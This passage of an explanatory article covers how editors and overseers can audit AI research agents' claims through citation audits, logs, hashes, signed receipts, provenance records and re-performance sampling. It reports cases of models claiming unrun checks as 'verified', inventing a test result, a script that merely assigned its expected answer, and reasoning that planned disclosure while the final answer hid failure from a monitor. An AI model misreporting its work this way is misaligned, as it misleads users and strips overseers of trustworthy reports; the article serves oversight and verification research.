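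#### Pages that support the claim and are wrong

Comparing a sentence with the page it cites does not show whether the page is true. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and cited fake news articles as evidence. In the EBU audit, Perplexity drew partly on a satirical Radio France column to explain Tesla's unpopularity, without indicating that the column was satire. ChatGPT and Copilot both relied on a Czech website that the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation, according to the country's public radio.

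Yle's journalists noticed that the assistants presented social media posts and personal blogs as if they were as reliable as established news organisations. An agent that does this resembles Lackey's Quinn, who believes whatever Kevin tells him, and it can mislead even when it quotes every page accurately.

To catch such errors, an auditor has to look beyond the cited page. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for comparing research reports that does some of this. It checks only claims important enough to affect the comparison, opening the cited page first and then, if necessary, running a limited search for other evidence. In 69 of 80 cases, the software agreed with human judges about which of two reports was better. The judges were choosing the more useful report, so this agreement doesn't measure how often the software would notice a false source.

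None of these audits counted how often research agents cite pages that are wrong. That would require someone to check independently whether each claim is true, which is the laborious work people hope to give to the agents.

### When the audit is wrong

Audits can also be wrong. An early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a study of references in survey papers about AI, put the rate of phantom citations at 17 percent. After checking the source files of 50 papers, the study put the share of fabricated references at about 0.14 percent. The higher figure came from the way the software had extracted and classified the references.

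Rare errors are especially hard to count. If 0.14 percent of references are fabricated and an auditor's software wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine ones, it will raise about seven false alarms for every real fabrication. The fabrications the study found were also hard to spot because they combined details of real publications to describe ones that do not exist.

The same problem is less serious for the audit by Onweller and colleagues, because a judging model that was wrong in one case out of 20 could not lower a support rate from 95 percent to 48 percent. It matters more for small differences, such as the one between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

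### Cases from inside the developers

An outside auditor can grade only what a user sees, while a developer can also read what happened between the request and the report. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic describes problems it found in 886 everyday uses by its own staff of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it was not, and in 3 it invented details.

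One of the 16 is the revenue workflow that the model called "verified end-to-end" after checking its structure, permissions and data types but not running it. The model also told the user that "the run should go through". When the run failed, the model acknowledged that it had relied on offline checks. But it had a procedure for running the application and watching the result, which would have exposed the fault.

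The checks the model ran were sensible, and each could have caught some kind of mistake, but none could have caught a fault that appeared only when the workflow ran. If the model had written "the structure, permissions and data types are correct, but I have not run it", its report would have been accurate, and the user would have known what to do next.

In another case, the model reported the result of a test it had not run. An employee was using it to look for bugs in a new feature that stores customers' credentials in "vaults". The model suspected that if two vaults held credentials with the same name, the system might pick the wrong one. It created a session to test this but did nothing in it. It nevertheless wrote in its findings that the system's choice was "indeterminate" and that one customer's requests could go through with another customer's credentials.

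Sixty turns later, the employee asked whether there was any proof. The model looked at the test session and found that it contained "zero events". It then explained that "indeterminate" had been the wrong word because it implied that the model had observed the system behaving unpredictably, "when the truth is *we never looked*."

The vulnerability may have been real, but the model had only a plausible theory about how the software would behave, which it reported as a finding. An overseer who skimmed the trace could also have been misled, because the trace would have shown that the model had created a test session. The overseer would have had to open the session to see that it was empty.

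Anthropic also describes further mistakes involving the software release that the model declared healthy after searching the logs for one error name. After staff realised that something was wrong, the model underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20. It also repeated a claim from a subagent, a second copy of Claude working for it, that linked an alert to the incident. The alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change that caused the incident, so comparing the two times would have ruled out the link. The model compared them only after the user asked whether it was sure.

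Agents can exaggerate claims as they pass them on. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a group of agents that emailed charities about a tool. One charity, Heifer, replied that it could not accept their request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "declined" the tool but had also "validated" it, and they began citing this as "social proof". Over tens of emails the story became more elaborate, until Sonnet told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, when in fact another agent, o3, had run that test. One agent had correctly interpreted the email it received from Heifer but still didn't notice that the story was wrong. A newcomer reading the emails would have seen several agents agreeing and citing a named charity as the source.

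Anthropic used Claude to search the transcripts for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. Its staff then chose cases to publish partly for their severity and partly for their clarity, so the published cases are probably more serious and clearer than most.

Anthropic illustrated ordinary use with sessions near the median for the value of the work, and one of them contains a false claim of verification. In this largely successful session, the model ran a script that translated test prompts into six languages, then submitted its code changes as "verified by tonight's run", although it had changed the code after the run. The user had to press it to run the final version. *AgentSWE* found the same mistake in coding agents, which suggests that it isn't limited to one company's staff or one model.

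Before agents became widespread, researchers had already described models reporting checks they had not run. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it had no way to run. That model is now mainly of historical interest, and such false reports are relatively easy to expose, because anyone who knows which tools a model has can tell that the check never happened.

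OpenAI's 2026 example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol called an equation "computed and verified", is harder to detect because the model did have a script, but the script only assigned the expected value. Rerunning it would have produced that value whether or not it was correct, so a reviewer would have had to read the code to find the problem.

According to OpenAI, the model knew that it had not done the calculation. OpenAI learned of the case from an automated monitor that looks for misbehaviour in the company's internal use of the model. OpenAI has published only the monitor's two-sentence summary, so outsiders can't examine the evidence about what the model knew. Anthropic, by contrast, printed excerpts from its transcripts.

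Monitors can also miss cases. In OpenAI's tests with unavailable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned in its reasoning to disclose the failure, then presented unverified work as complete in its final answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the false report.

### From counts to rates

Dividing 16 by 886 gives 1.8 percent, an uncertain estimate of how often Claude Mythos 5 falsely reports work as done or verified. If the 886 uses were a random sample, chance alone would leave the true figure between about 1.1 and 2.9 percent. The greater uncertainty is about what the two numbers count.

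The 886 include every kind of use, and in some of them the model may never have claimed to have finished or verified anything. If it made such a claim in only 400, the rate among those is 4 percent. Claude found the 16 cases by searching the transcripts, and if it found only half of the cases there, the rate doubles to 8 percent. In each case of false reporting that Anthropic describes in detail, something later in the conversation exposed the error, such as a production incident, a failed run or a sceptical employee. A false report that nobody questioned would have been harder to find.

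Anthropic collected the cases to show where the model falls short of a competent researcher. A few clear examples can do that, but they were not meant to measure how often it happens. OpenAI likewise warns that its internal results do not directly measure safety outside the company, because other people give the model different work.

An audit has a clear denominator, since the auditors choose the questions and grade all the answers. But the rate they find depends heavily on which questions they choose. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU found significant problems in 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing, and in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Rao and colleagues found that 4 percent of the links in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about mathematics were dead, compared with 17 percent in its answers about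 healthcare.

An audit's result can also depend on how much searching it allows. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the claims they were attached to fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

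Products also change. The BBC ran its own audit before joining the larger one, and the share of answers with significant problems in its results fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. Audits are good for comparing two versions or two products that answer the same questions under the same rules, but they are much less useful for predicting how often an agent will go wrong on somebody else's work.

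Case reports are more useful for deciding what to look for. An editor who has read about the empty test session will know to check what a session contains as well as whether it exists. The script that assigned its own answer gives her a reason to read code before trusting its output. To find out how often her own agent makes such mistakes, she would have to audit its reports on the kind of story she edits. If she checked 100 randomly chosen citations against their pages and every page supported its claim, the true rate of unsupported citations could still be as high as 3 percent.

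## What logs, source links and signed records can prove

An editor can learn from an audit how often an agent misreports its checks, but not whether a particular report misstates them. To find that out, she needs a record of the work behind the report. These records differ in who writes them and how much she has to take on trust. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Record | Who writes it | Questions it helps to answer | How it can mislead |
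|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The model | None by itself | It can describe a check that never ran |
| Visible reasoning | The model | Uptake | It can leave out what shaped the answer |
| Log of tool calls | The harness | Occurrence, discrimination | Its keeper can edit it, and a logged call may have made no difference |
| Saved copy of a source, with a hash | Whoever saves the page | Independence, uptake | The page itself may be wrong |
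| Link from a sentence to a passage | Usually the model | Uptake, accurate report | The passage may not support the sentence |
| Signed receipt | The tool or website | Occurrence | A valid signature can cover a wrong answer |
| Result that anyone can check | Anyone | Discrimination, uptake | It may settle a different question from the one asked |

### The model's own account

Wang and colleagues sort the connections in a trace by source. The harness records some as they happen, a person or another model works out others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest, for example by citing a page. Declared connections are the weakest, and the agent's summary consists entirely of them.

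Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, though some developers show users only a summary of it. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as its answer, so Wang and colleagues count it as declared too, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached the answer. Qwen3 32B's false claim to have a stock-price tool appeared in its reasoning.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what drove its answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20 percent of cases. An editor who writes "I'm fairly sure 12 percent is right, please verify" gives a similar hint. The agent may agree because of her remark, then write reasoning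 that discusses only the monthly counts. Faithfulness also depends on where and how such cues reach the model, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026).

Visible reasoning is better at exposing a bad check than at confirming a good one. In Bronder's puzzle, Qwen3-32B wrote that a YES would leave two qualifiers but still named a winner, and the mistake was visible only in the reasoning. *Mind the GAP* looks for a similar pattern, in which a model acknowledges a risk in its reasoning but still makes a forbidden tool call. A description of a careful check is much weaker evidence, because a model can write one without doing the check. Reasoning is more informative when the model has to write out the steps to do the task, as in a long calculation.

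*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring visible reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that some misbehaviour will escape notice and that developers' decisions could make the reasoning less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

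### What a log of tool calls should contain

The harness carries out the agent's tool calls, so it can record them without relying on the model's account. Wang and colleagues' survey implies that a useful record of a call would include:

- the tool, and the description of it that the model received
- the inputs, and where each one came from
- the full result, including any error
- the time, who or what made the call, and with what permissions
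- the later steps and claims that used the result.

For the ridership check, the record would show that the agent got a table's address from the transit agency's statistics page, downloaded the table of 24 monthly counts, and used those counts in its calculation. If the record left out where the address came from, the editor could not tell whether the agent found the table itself or followed a link in the press release.

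Such a log can establish that a call happened and what it returned. It is harder to establish whether the result affected the agent's answer. *FaithEyes* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools to examine images, cites a finding that in about half of the cases where the agent answered correctly, none of its tool calls had returned an image of the object in question.

To learn whether a result influenced a later step, somebody has to run the step again with the result changed or removed, as Bronder did by altering one character in a lookup. Recording more detail is not enough. The editor's staff could give the agent a copy of the table in which the 2025 counts add up to 42.8 million. If the agent still reported a rise of 12 percent, they would know that the table had not determined its answer. A person or a model has to judge separately whether a result supports a claim. Wang and colleagues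 therefore advise developers to spend money on replaying runs and on consistent rules for judging support, rather than on logging every word the model produces.

### When a reviewer sees a shortened log

Logs of long tasks are too long for most people to read, and sometimes too long for a model, so systems shorten them. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how this affects AI verifiers. They asked seven models to judge recorded agent runs from four collections, for example on whether a step was correct or a run was safe. Each model judged the same run from the full log and from three shortened versions. One version presented several small operations as a single action. Another showed that the agent had delegated part of the task and what result it received, but not the delegated work. The last replaced earlier history with a marker.

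Of the judgements that verifiers got right with the full log, they gave a wrong verdict or no usable verdict on 31.0 percent when operations were combined, 30.9 percent when delegated work was hidden, and 20.3 percent when the earlier history was missing.

A wrong verdict and a missing verdict have very different consequences for an overseer. When operations were combined, verifiers that only gave a verdict were wrong in 15.8 percent of cases and gave no verdict in 0.7 percent. Verifiers that first had to identify their evidence and decide whether it was enough were wrong in 10.6 percent and gave no verdict in 24.0 percent. The second group has the higher failure rate in the study, but declining to judge is often the right response to missing evidence. An editor would usually prefer "the log doesn't show which table the agent used" to a confident but wrong verdict.

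Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5 percent of the lost judgements and spoiled 5.2 percent of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same shortened log recovered 23 to 33 percent of lost judgements, depending on the model and collection. Adding the names and order of the hidden actions, without their inputs or results, recovered 34 to 54 percent, and restoring everything recovered 74 to 83 percent. A list of the tools an agent called is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what they returned.

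Asking the verifiers again recovered some of the lost judgements, which suggests that some of the losses came from inconsistency, not a lack of evidence. Even with full logs, no verifier scored above 78 percent on balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on each type of case, such as safe and unsafe runs. Some of the "lost" judgements may have been lucky guesses. But restoring the exact record produced a large gain, which is a good reason to keep the full log even if reviewers normally read a summary.

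### A saved copy and its hash

A log entry that gives only a web address is of little use once the page changes. The harness can save the page and calculate a hash, the short code that investigators use to detect changes to a file. It works like this:

1. The harness saves the page as a file.
2. A hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns the file's contents into a code of fixed length. SHA-256 produces 64 letters and digits, however long the file is.
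3. Anyone who later receives the file runs the same function and compares the codes.

The sum of the digits in a table is a crude hash. It would catch many typing errors, but not a change from 44.8 to 48.4, which leaves the sum the same. SHA-256 mixes the data so that changing one digit produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A hash can't show that the file was genuine when the hash was calculated, because the agent's operator could have edited the table first. The hash is more useful once someone else has a copy. If the harness sends it to the editor on 3 March, a file that matches it in June must already have existed on 3 March. She still has to take the operator's word that the file came from the transit agency.

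Hashes can protect a whole log in the same way. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters entry 40, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 41. The log's keeper could hide the change by recalculating every later entry, but if the editor already has a copy of the latest hash, the recalculated log won't match it. The hashes can't reveal anything the harness never logged.

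Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary logs from tamper-evident logs and from attested logs, which carry some proof that a reader outside the organisation can check. None of the published descriptions of agent logging systems they reviewed established that the logs were tamper-evident or attested. An ordinary log is adequate for a developer debugging her own system, but an outside auditor who relies on one has to trust whoever kept it.

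### From a sentence back to its evidence

Even with a complete log and saved pages, the editor may have to search hundreds of entries for the one behind a sentence. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, gives software a common way to record such connections. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing, such as a table, a number or a report.
- An activity is something that happens over time, such as a download or a calculation.
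- An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, such as a person, an organisation or a program. The word is broader here than in "AI agent".

A PROV record of the ridership check would list the agency's table as the input to the calculation, the figure of 12 percent as its output, and the AI agent as the one that carried it out. The editor could trace the figure back to the table. If the agency later revised its December count, she could also trace forwards from the table to every article that used the old count.

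PROV describes how things were produced, but it has no relation for "this evidence supports that claim", so Wang and colleagues add support and contradiction to its vocabulary. A calculation can use a table and still produce a figure that the table doesn't support.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to write these connections as it answers. For each sentence, the model names the tool call it relied on, identifies the relevant part of the result and labels how the two are related. A quotation reuses the evidence directly, a compression condenses it faithfully, and an inference draws a conclusion from it. If the agency's table gives an annual total, "the agency recorded 44.8 million boardings" is a quotation, while "boardings rose 12 percent" is an inference.

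The labels are useful because each type needs a different check. A program can look for a quotation in the saved result. To check a compression, someone has to read the passage and consider what the agent left out, such as a note that the December count is provisional. To check an inference, the reader has to repeat the reasoning.

During training, a verifier checked whether each record was correctly formatted, the tool call existed, and the cited evidence was authentic and supported the sentence in the way the label stated. An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and every record passed. The reward was larger if more of the model's tool calls contributed to the answer.

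Yu and colleagues tested the results on 2,550 questions about images, all using the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct answers | Tool calls | Traceability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 26.6% | 5,580 | – |
| Examples of tool use | 70.9% | 4,949 | – |
| Examples with sentence records | 73.6% | 4,034 | 77.5% |
| The same, then rewards for valid records | 78.2% | 3,486 | 93.6% |

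Most of the improvement in accuracy came from ordinary training on tool use. Sentence records and the rewards added about seven percentage points and cut tool calls by 30 percent. The paper reports that the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost 24 points, but Gemini had not been trained on these questions.

The model scored much higher on traceability than on correct answers, so some of its wrong answers evidently had valid records. The records in the training data came from a model that already had the right answer, which makes them closer to explanations written afterwards than to notes taken during the work. Yu and colleagues tried to remove empty citations by hiding each piece of cited evidence and discarding the example if the answer and its records stayed the same. They acknowledge that a valid record doesn't prove that the model used the evidence internally. This may not matter much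 to an editor, who can print a sentence if the cited passage supports it, however the model arrived at it.

### Receipts signed by a tool or website

The operator of the harness controls the log, and usually the saved pages too. A tool or website can provide evidence that the operator can't forge by signing what it sends. If the transit agency signed its data, the process would work as follows:

1. The agency creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
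2. When the agent requests the monthly counts, the agency's server hashes its reply and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. The agent passes the reply and the signature to the editor.
4. The editor's software hashes the reply and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

The check fails if anyone has changed a digit or signed with a different private key. But the editor needs a trustworthy way to learn that the public key belongs to the agency, and the agency has to keep its private key safe.

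*How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* (wshoffner.dev) describes a small test of signed receipts. A developer asked 78 agents to find and use a formatting service on his company's website, and he made the service harder to find each round. Every successful reply from the service carried a code that only the service could produce, calculated from the reply and the time. He accepted a claim of success only if the code was valid, the time fell within the right round, and no other agent had presented the same code. The second condition ruled out old receipts, and the third stopped several agents from sharing one success. All 53 successes he recorded passed.

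The receipts exposed fewer invented successes than he expected, because most agents that failed admitted it. One receipt also confirmed a success that he might otherwise have rejected. The agent's report falsely listed a single request, when finding and then using the service required at least two, but the receipt showed that the agent had used the service.

His codes have two weaknesses that matter for other uses. The service used the same secret to create and check them, so a reader has to ask the service whether a receipt is valid. A public-key signature avoids this. The codes also covered the reply but not the request. If the transit agency signed only "44.8 million", an agent could present the total for one year as the total for another, so the signature should cover the request as well as the reply.

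The developer writes that failures needed no checking because they produced no receipt. That rule works for counting successes, but not for learning why an agent failed. When he moved the service to an unusual address, five of eight agents wrongly reported that the site had no such service, and the missing receipts could not reveal the error.

### Proving where a picture or page came from

Photographs can carry signatures too. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for signed records called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement to a file, describing how it made or changed the file. The statement includes a hash of the content, which no longer matches the picture if someone alters it without recording the change. Each program that supports the standard can add its own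 statement, which gives the reader an editing history.

Credentials of this kind could have helped with the burning building in Glasgow that chatbots wrongly located in Tel Aviv, if the camera had signed the date and location. But many cameras don't produce credentials, and a screenshot or an upload to a website can remove them, so a picture without them is not necessarily false. A picture with valid credentials can also mislead, because if a photographer pointed a signing camera at a screen displaying a fake, the credentials would correctly show that the camera had taken the photograph.

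Most web pages have no signature that a reader can check later. The padlock in a browser indicates an encrypted connection to the right website, but this protects only the browser and the server. Both hold the keys that protect the data, so a visitor could use them to fabricate a reply, and a recording of the session can't prove to anyone else what the website sent.

If an outside archive such as the Wayback Machine saves the agency's table on the same day as the agent does, the editor can compare the two copies without trusting the agent's operator. This doesn't work for pages behind a login or websites that show different visitors different things.

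Another method, the TLSNotary protocol, adds a witness called a notary to the connection. The visitor and the notary each hold part of the keys, so the visitor can't invent a reply alone. The notary can vouch for the session without reading the page, and the visitor can later reveal only selected parts of it. The editor has to trust that the two did not collude. She doesn't need such a proof for a public ridership table, which she can open herself, but it might be worthwhile for a bank balance or a price that disappeared within an hour.

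### A perfect record of a poor search

All these methods can work as intended and still fail to expose a false claim. Suppose the search tool in Jeffries's archive had signed its reply, "Found 20 document(s)". The editor could prove that the tool sent those words, when it sent them, and that nobody had changed them since, but the archive would still hold 4,772 matching documents. Similarly, the Claude model that searched release logs for one error name missed some 77,000 errors. A complete, signed and hashed record of that search would prove that it took place, but not that it was thorough.

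Wang and colleagues make the same point about attestation, which they warn "should not be read as evidence of correctness". Readers may mistake a signature or a long trace for a mark of quality. In terms of the likelihood ratio, secure records reduce the chance that a "verified" report describes no check, but they don't make a weak check more likely to reject a false claim. A search for the press release's own wording is still almost worthless as a test, even if the editor can prove that the agent ran it.

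Records help an engineer discover that a check was weak, provided she reads them. The log of the release check would contain the search term, and a competent engineer might ask why the agent searched for only one term.

### Results that anyone can check

Readers can check some claims without knowing how the agent reached them. If an agent reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, whether the agent found them by a clever method, by guessing, or in someone else's notes.

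Computer-checked proofs extend this to advanced mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs. A small part of its software, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules and earlier results. In an early example from 2024, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, wrote Lean proofs that solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

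A reader who runs the checker doesn't have to trust the model's summary, its reasoning or its log. Failed attempts weakened the ridership calculation as evidence, but a valid proof is just as good if the model found it on its thousandth attempt.

The reader still has to trust the proof checker and its basic assumptions, and to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means. This can be difficult. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, 2 minus 3 equals 0, so a theorem that involves subtraction may differ from the one a mathematician had in mind. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even number that is both greater and smaller than 2 is a sum of two primes" is easy to prove because no such number exists. Lean would accept both kinds of theorem, so somebody who understands the subject has to read the statement, though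 not necessarily the proof.

Few of the claims editors care about can meet this standard. Lean could prove that 44.8 is 12 percent more than 40.0, but not that 44.8 million passengers boarded buses. Part of a factual claim may still come close. If the agent provides the 24 monthly counts and the formula, the editor can repeat the calculation in a spreadsheet within a minute, and then she needs to trust other people only for the counts.

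### What keeping records costs

Saving everything an agent reads can take up a lot of space. If a company runs an agent 1,000 times a day and each run opens 50 pages of two megabytes each, complete copies would fill 100 gigabytes a day, or about 36 terabytes a year. Keeping only the text might reduce this to a hundredth, but would lose the charts and layout that sometimes explain a mistake. The harness can also use hashes to detect pages it has already saved and store each one only once.

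Privacy is often a harder problem than storage. Wang and colleagues point out that traces can contain personal data, confidential documents, passwords and the contents of an agent's long-term memory. A magazine's log could contain the name of an anonymous source, which a thief or a court order might expose. Limiting who can read the log and deleting it after a fixed period reduce the risk, but no one can use a deleted log to investigate an error discovered later.

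The magazine could give an outside auditor hashes in place of the sensitive entries. If the magazine later revealed an entry, the auditor could confirm that it had not changed. But hashing alone does not hide short or predictable information. Someone could recover a phone number, for example, by hashing every possible number until one matched. Adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

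Selective disclosure also lets the operator choose what the auditor sees. If an agent tried five ridership calculations, its operator could reveal only the one that gave 12 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting the structure of a trace, meaning its steps, their connections and their order, without disclosing the contents. The auditor could then see that there were five calculations and ask about the other four.

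## Procedures an overseer can require

Somebody has to test a check to learn how often it would pass a false figure, because a record of the check does not show this. Financial auditors face a similar problem, because they have to decide what evidence would support the managers' claim that a company's accounts are right.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for the auditors of listed companies. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, ranks evidence by source. In general, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is more reliable than evidence from inside the company, evidence an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence she gets indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. Collecting more evidence of the same type doesn't make up for its poor quality. The standard also distinguishes several ways of getting evidence, which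 apply fairly well to agents.

| Procedure | What an auditor does | Equivalent for the ridership claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks people who should know | Ask the agent whether it checked |
| Inspection | Examines records and documents | Read the trace and the saved table |
| Confirmation | Gets a written reply directly from another party | Have the transit agency send its totals to the editor |
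| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Add up the 24 monthly counts again |
| Reperformance | Independently carries out the procedure again | Find the table, choose the months and calculate the increase |

An agent saying "I verified this" is like a company's own staff saying, when asked, that a control works. Under the standard, asking them is not enough by itself to show that it does.

### Repeating a random sample

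An overseer can use re-performance to measure how often an agent's reports are false:

1. Collect the agent's finished reports of checks, for example all 600 from the past month.
2. Choose some of them with a random number generator.
3. Have someone else carry out each chosen check again, starting from the original sources.
4. Count the reports that prove false, because the check never happened or did not give the result the agent reported.

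If a fraction *p* of all the reports is false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all prove sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest false-report rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

95 percent upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Twenty repeats with no false reports put an upper bound of about 14 percent on the rate of false reports. With 59 such repeats the bound is about 5 percent, and with 299 it is about 1 percent. One false report among 59 repeats raises the bound from 5 to about 8 percent. An overseer who wants a 5 percent bound even with one false report should plan on 93 repeats from the start.

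The number of repeats hardly depends on how many reports the agent has written. If each repeat takes ten minutes, 59 repeats take about ten hours, whether the agent has written 600 reports or 60,000. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 50 hours.

The formula is valid only if the overseer chooses items at random. The PCAOB warns that auditors cannot project results to a whole population from items they selected for being large or suspicious. Many people who oversee agents choose what to check by judgement. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 software developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and heuristic judgement. That may be a good way to find errors, but it doesn't let the overseer estimate the overall error rate.

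The formula also assumes that the repeat is reliable. If the repeat catches only 80 percent of false reports, 59 clean repeats bound the rate of false reports at about 6 percent instead of 5. The agent must also be unable to tell which checks someone will repeat, or it might take more care over those. Choosing the sample after the agent has finished prevents this. The bound applies only to the model version, harness and kind of task that produced the reports.

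A small case study shows how a repeated check can go wrong. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) rechecked ten announcements of code fixes on their own multi-agent platform. They looked for each fix where the announcement placed it and recorded four failures, but the code existed in all four cases. Two fixes were in a different file and one was in a folder outside the area they searched. The fourth was within that area, and they could not reconstruct why their check had failed it. They tested only whether the code was present, not whether it worked. Whoever repeats a check should therefore write down exactly what counts as a failure before starting.

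Repeating an agent's check can show whether the check happened, whether the agent took the result into account and whether it reported the result accurately, but not whether the check could distinguish a true claim from a false one. If the check was a search for the press release's wording, fifty-nine repeats with no discrepancies would show only that the agent had reported it honestly, and the check would still be worthless.

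### Planting errors

An overseer can measure discrimination by giving the agent claims that she already knows to be true or false. In *The Verification Step Your Agent Pretended to Perform*, a blog post for developers, Pan (2026) recommends using true cases, obvious errors and subtle errors that only a real check would catch. If bus ridership rose 12 percent, for example, an obvious error might put the rise at 400 percent and a subtle one at 14 percent. An agent that answers from memory would probably reject 400 percent and accept the other two figures, so only the subtle error would expose it.

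The procedure is as follows:

1. Write false claims that resemble mistakes people have made, and pair each with a true version.
2. Confirm that a careful check can tell the two versions apart.
3. Mix them with ordinary work, and keep the list of planted claims where the agent can't read it.
4. Count how many true and false versions the agent passes, then remove the planted claims before anyone can publish them.

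An overseer can test the agent on true claims and on versions of them with subtle planted errors. If the agent marks 95 of 100 true claims and 10 of 100 false ones as "verified", it is about 9.5 times as likely to verify a true claim as one with that kind of error. The test needs the true claims because an agent that rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses such pairs to test models that review agents' records. For instance, one version of a record might include a successful tool call that the other lacks.

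Smyth and colleagues tested their planted defects before using them in long reviews. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and no longer reported it after they removed it.

Planted errors can reveal a weakness that ordinary use would hide. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) gave two AI verifiers files of evidence about computer networks. Both verifiers accepted all six sound files, but they also accepted all 24 files in which the researchers had planted one of four types of defect, such as an outdated reading or a summary presented as raw output. A simple program written beforehand to check for those defects rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound files.

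*From Prose to Properties* (2026) found a smaller gap in a test with 553 faults planted in evidence for research claims. A program caught all of them, while two AI judges given the same evidence caught 61.8 and 57.7 percent. The material came from only two papers and one engineering tool. In both experiments, the program did well because somebody had defined precisely what to look for. An overseer who can define an error that precisely should have a program check for it.

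Writing good false claims takes time and knowledge of the subject, which is the main drawback. The results also apply only to the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

### A success condition the agent cannot see

When an agent makes changes, such as correcting the ridership figure in five old articles, an overseer can decide in advance what would show that it has succeeded:

1. Before the agent starts, write a program that opens the five live pages and looks for the right figure in the right sentence.
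2. Store the program where the agent can't read or change it.
3. Run it when the agent stops.
4. If the agent's report and the program disagree, investigate before accepting the work.

This tests whether the agent reports its own work accurately. An agent that could read the program might satisfy it without doing the job, for instance by adding the figure in a place the program searches but readers don't see. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence* describes a browser-agent test in which a hidden condition of this kind exposed false successes.

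To check a claim about the world, the agent has to see part of the condition, such as that the editor means buses only and calendar years. Fixing these definitions beforehand makes the check better at separating true claims from false ones, because the agent can't try several definitions until one gives 12 percent.

Zhang and colleagues used such conditions to decide whether agents had configured a network correctly. For each requirement, they specified which device had to supply the evidence, what query to send, what answer would count and how recent it had to be. In 45 runs, decisions based on this evidence always matched those of a separate evaluator hidden from the agents; both found 32 successes and 13 failures. In another 27 cases, the researchers used evidence from the wrong device, substituted a record or kept a reading that a later fault had made obsolete. A reviewer that judged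 only the content accepted all 27, while the fixed rules rejected them all.

Preparing the conditions takes a lot of work, and they often contain mistakes. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checks in several tests of AI agents. In one collection of programming tasks, 36 of 106 checks still gave full marks to a correct solution after the auditors had removed part of it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in its own checks, 24 of which caused good work to be rejected. The researchers first blamed the model for all but one of the 28. Before relying on a condition, an overseer should therefore test it on one correct result and one that is nearly correct.

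### A second checker with its own evidence

A second checker who sees only the first one's evidence inherits its blind spots. To get an independent result, an overseer can:

1. Give the second checker the claim, but not the first checker's report.
2. Require evidence from a different original source.
3. Compare the two results, and have a person investigate any disagreement.

For the ridership claim, the second checker might use the agency's fare revenue, which comes from ticket machines instead of door sensors. This procedure addresses independence and usually takes about as much effort as the first check, though it may take more because the first check has often already used the best source.

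*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows that outside review can find errors a system's own validator misses. AI agents had built programs to check proofs generated by untrusted software. Part of the system went through six independent reviews and failed four, although its own validator reported full success every time. In the fourth round, the reviewers wrote a symbol that two parts of the system read differently, which allowed a false result to pass both. The developers then added a permanent test that compares the two readings on all their files and two million generated inputs.

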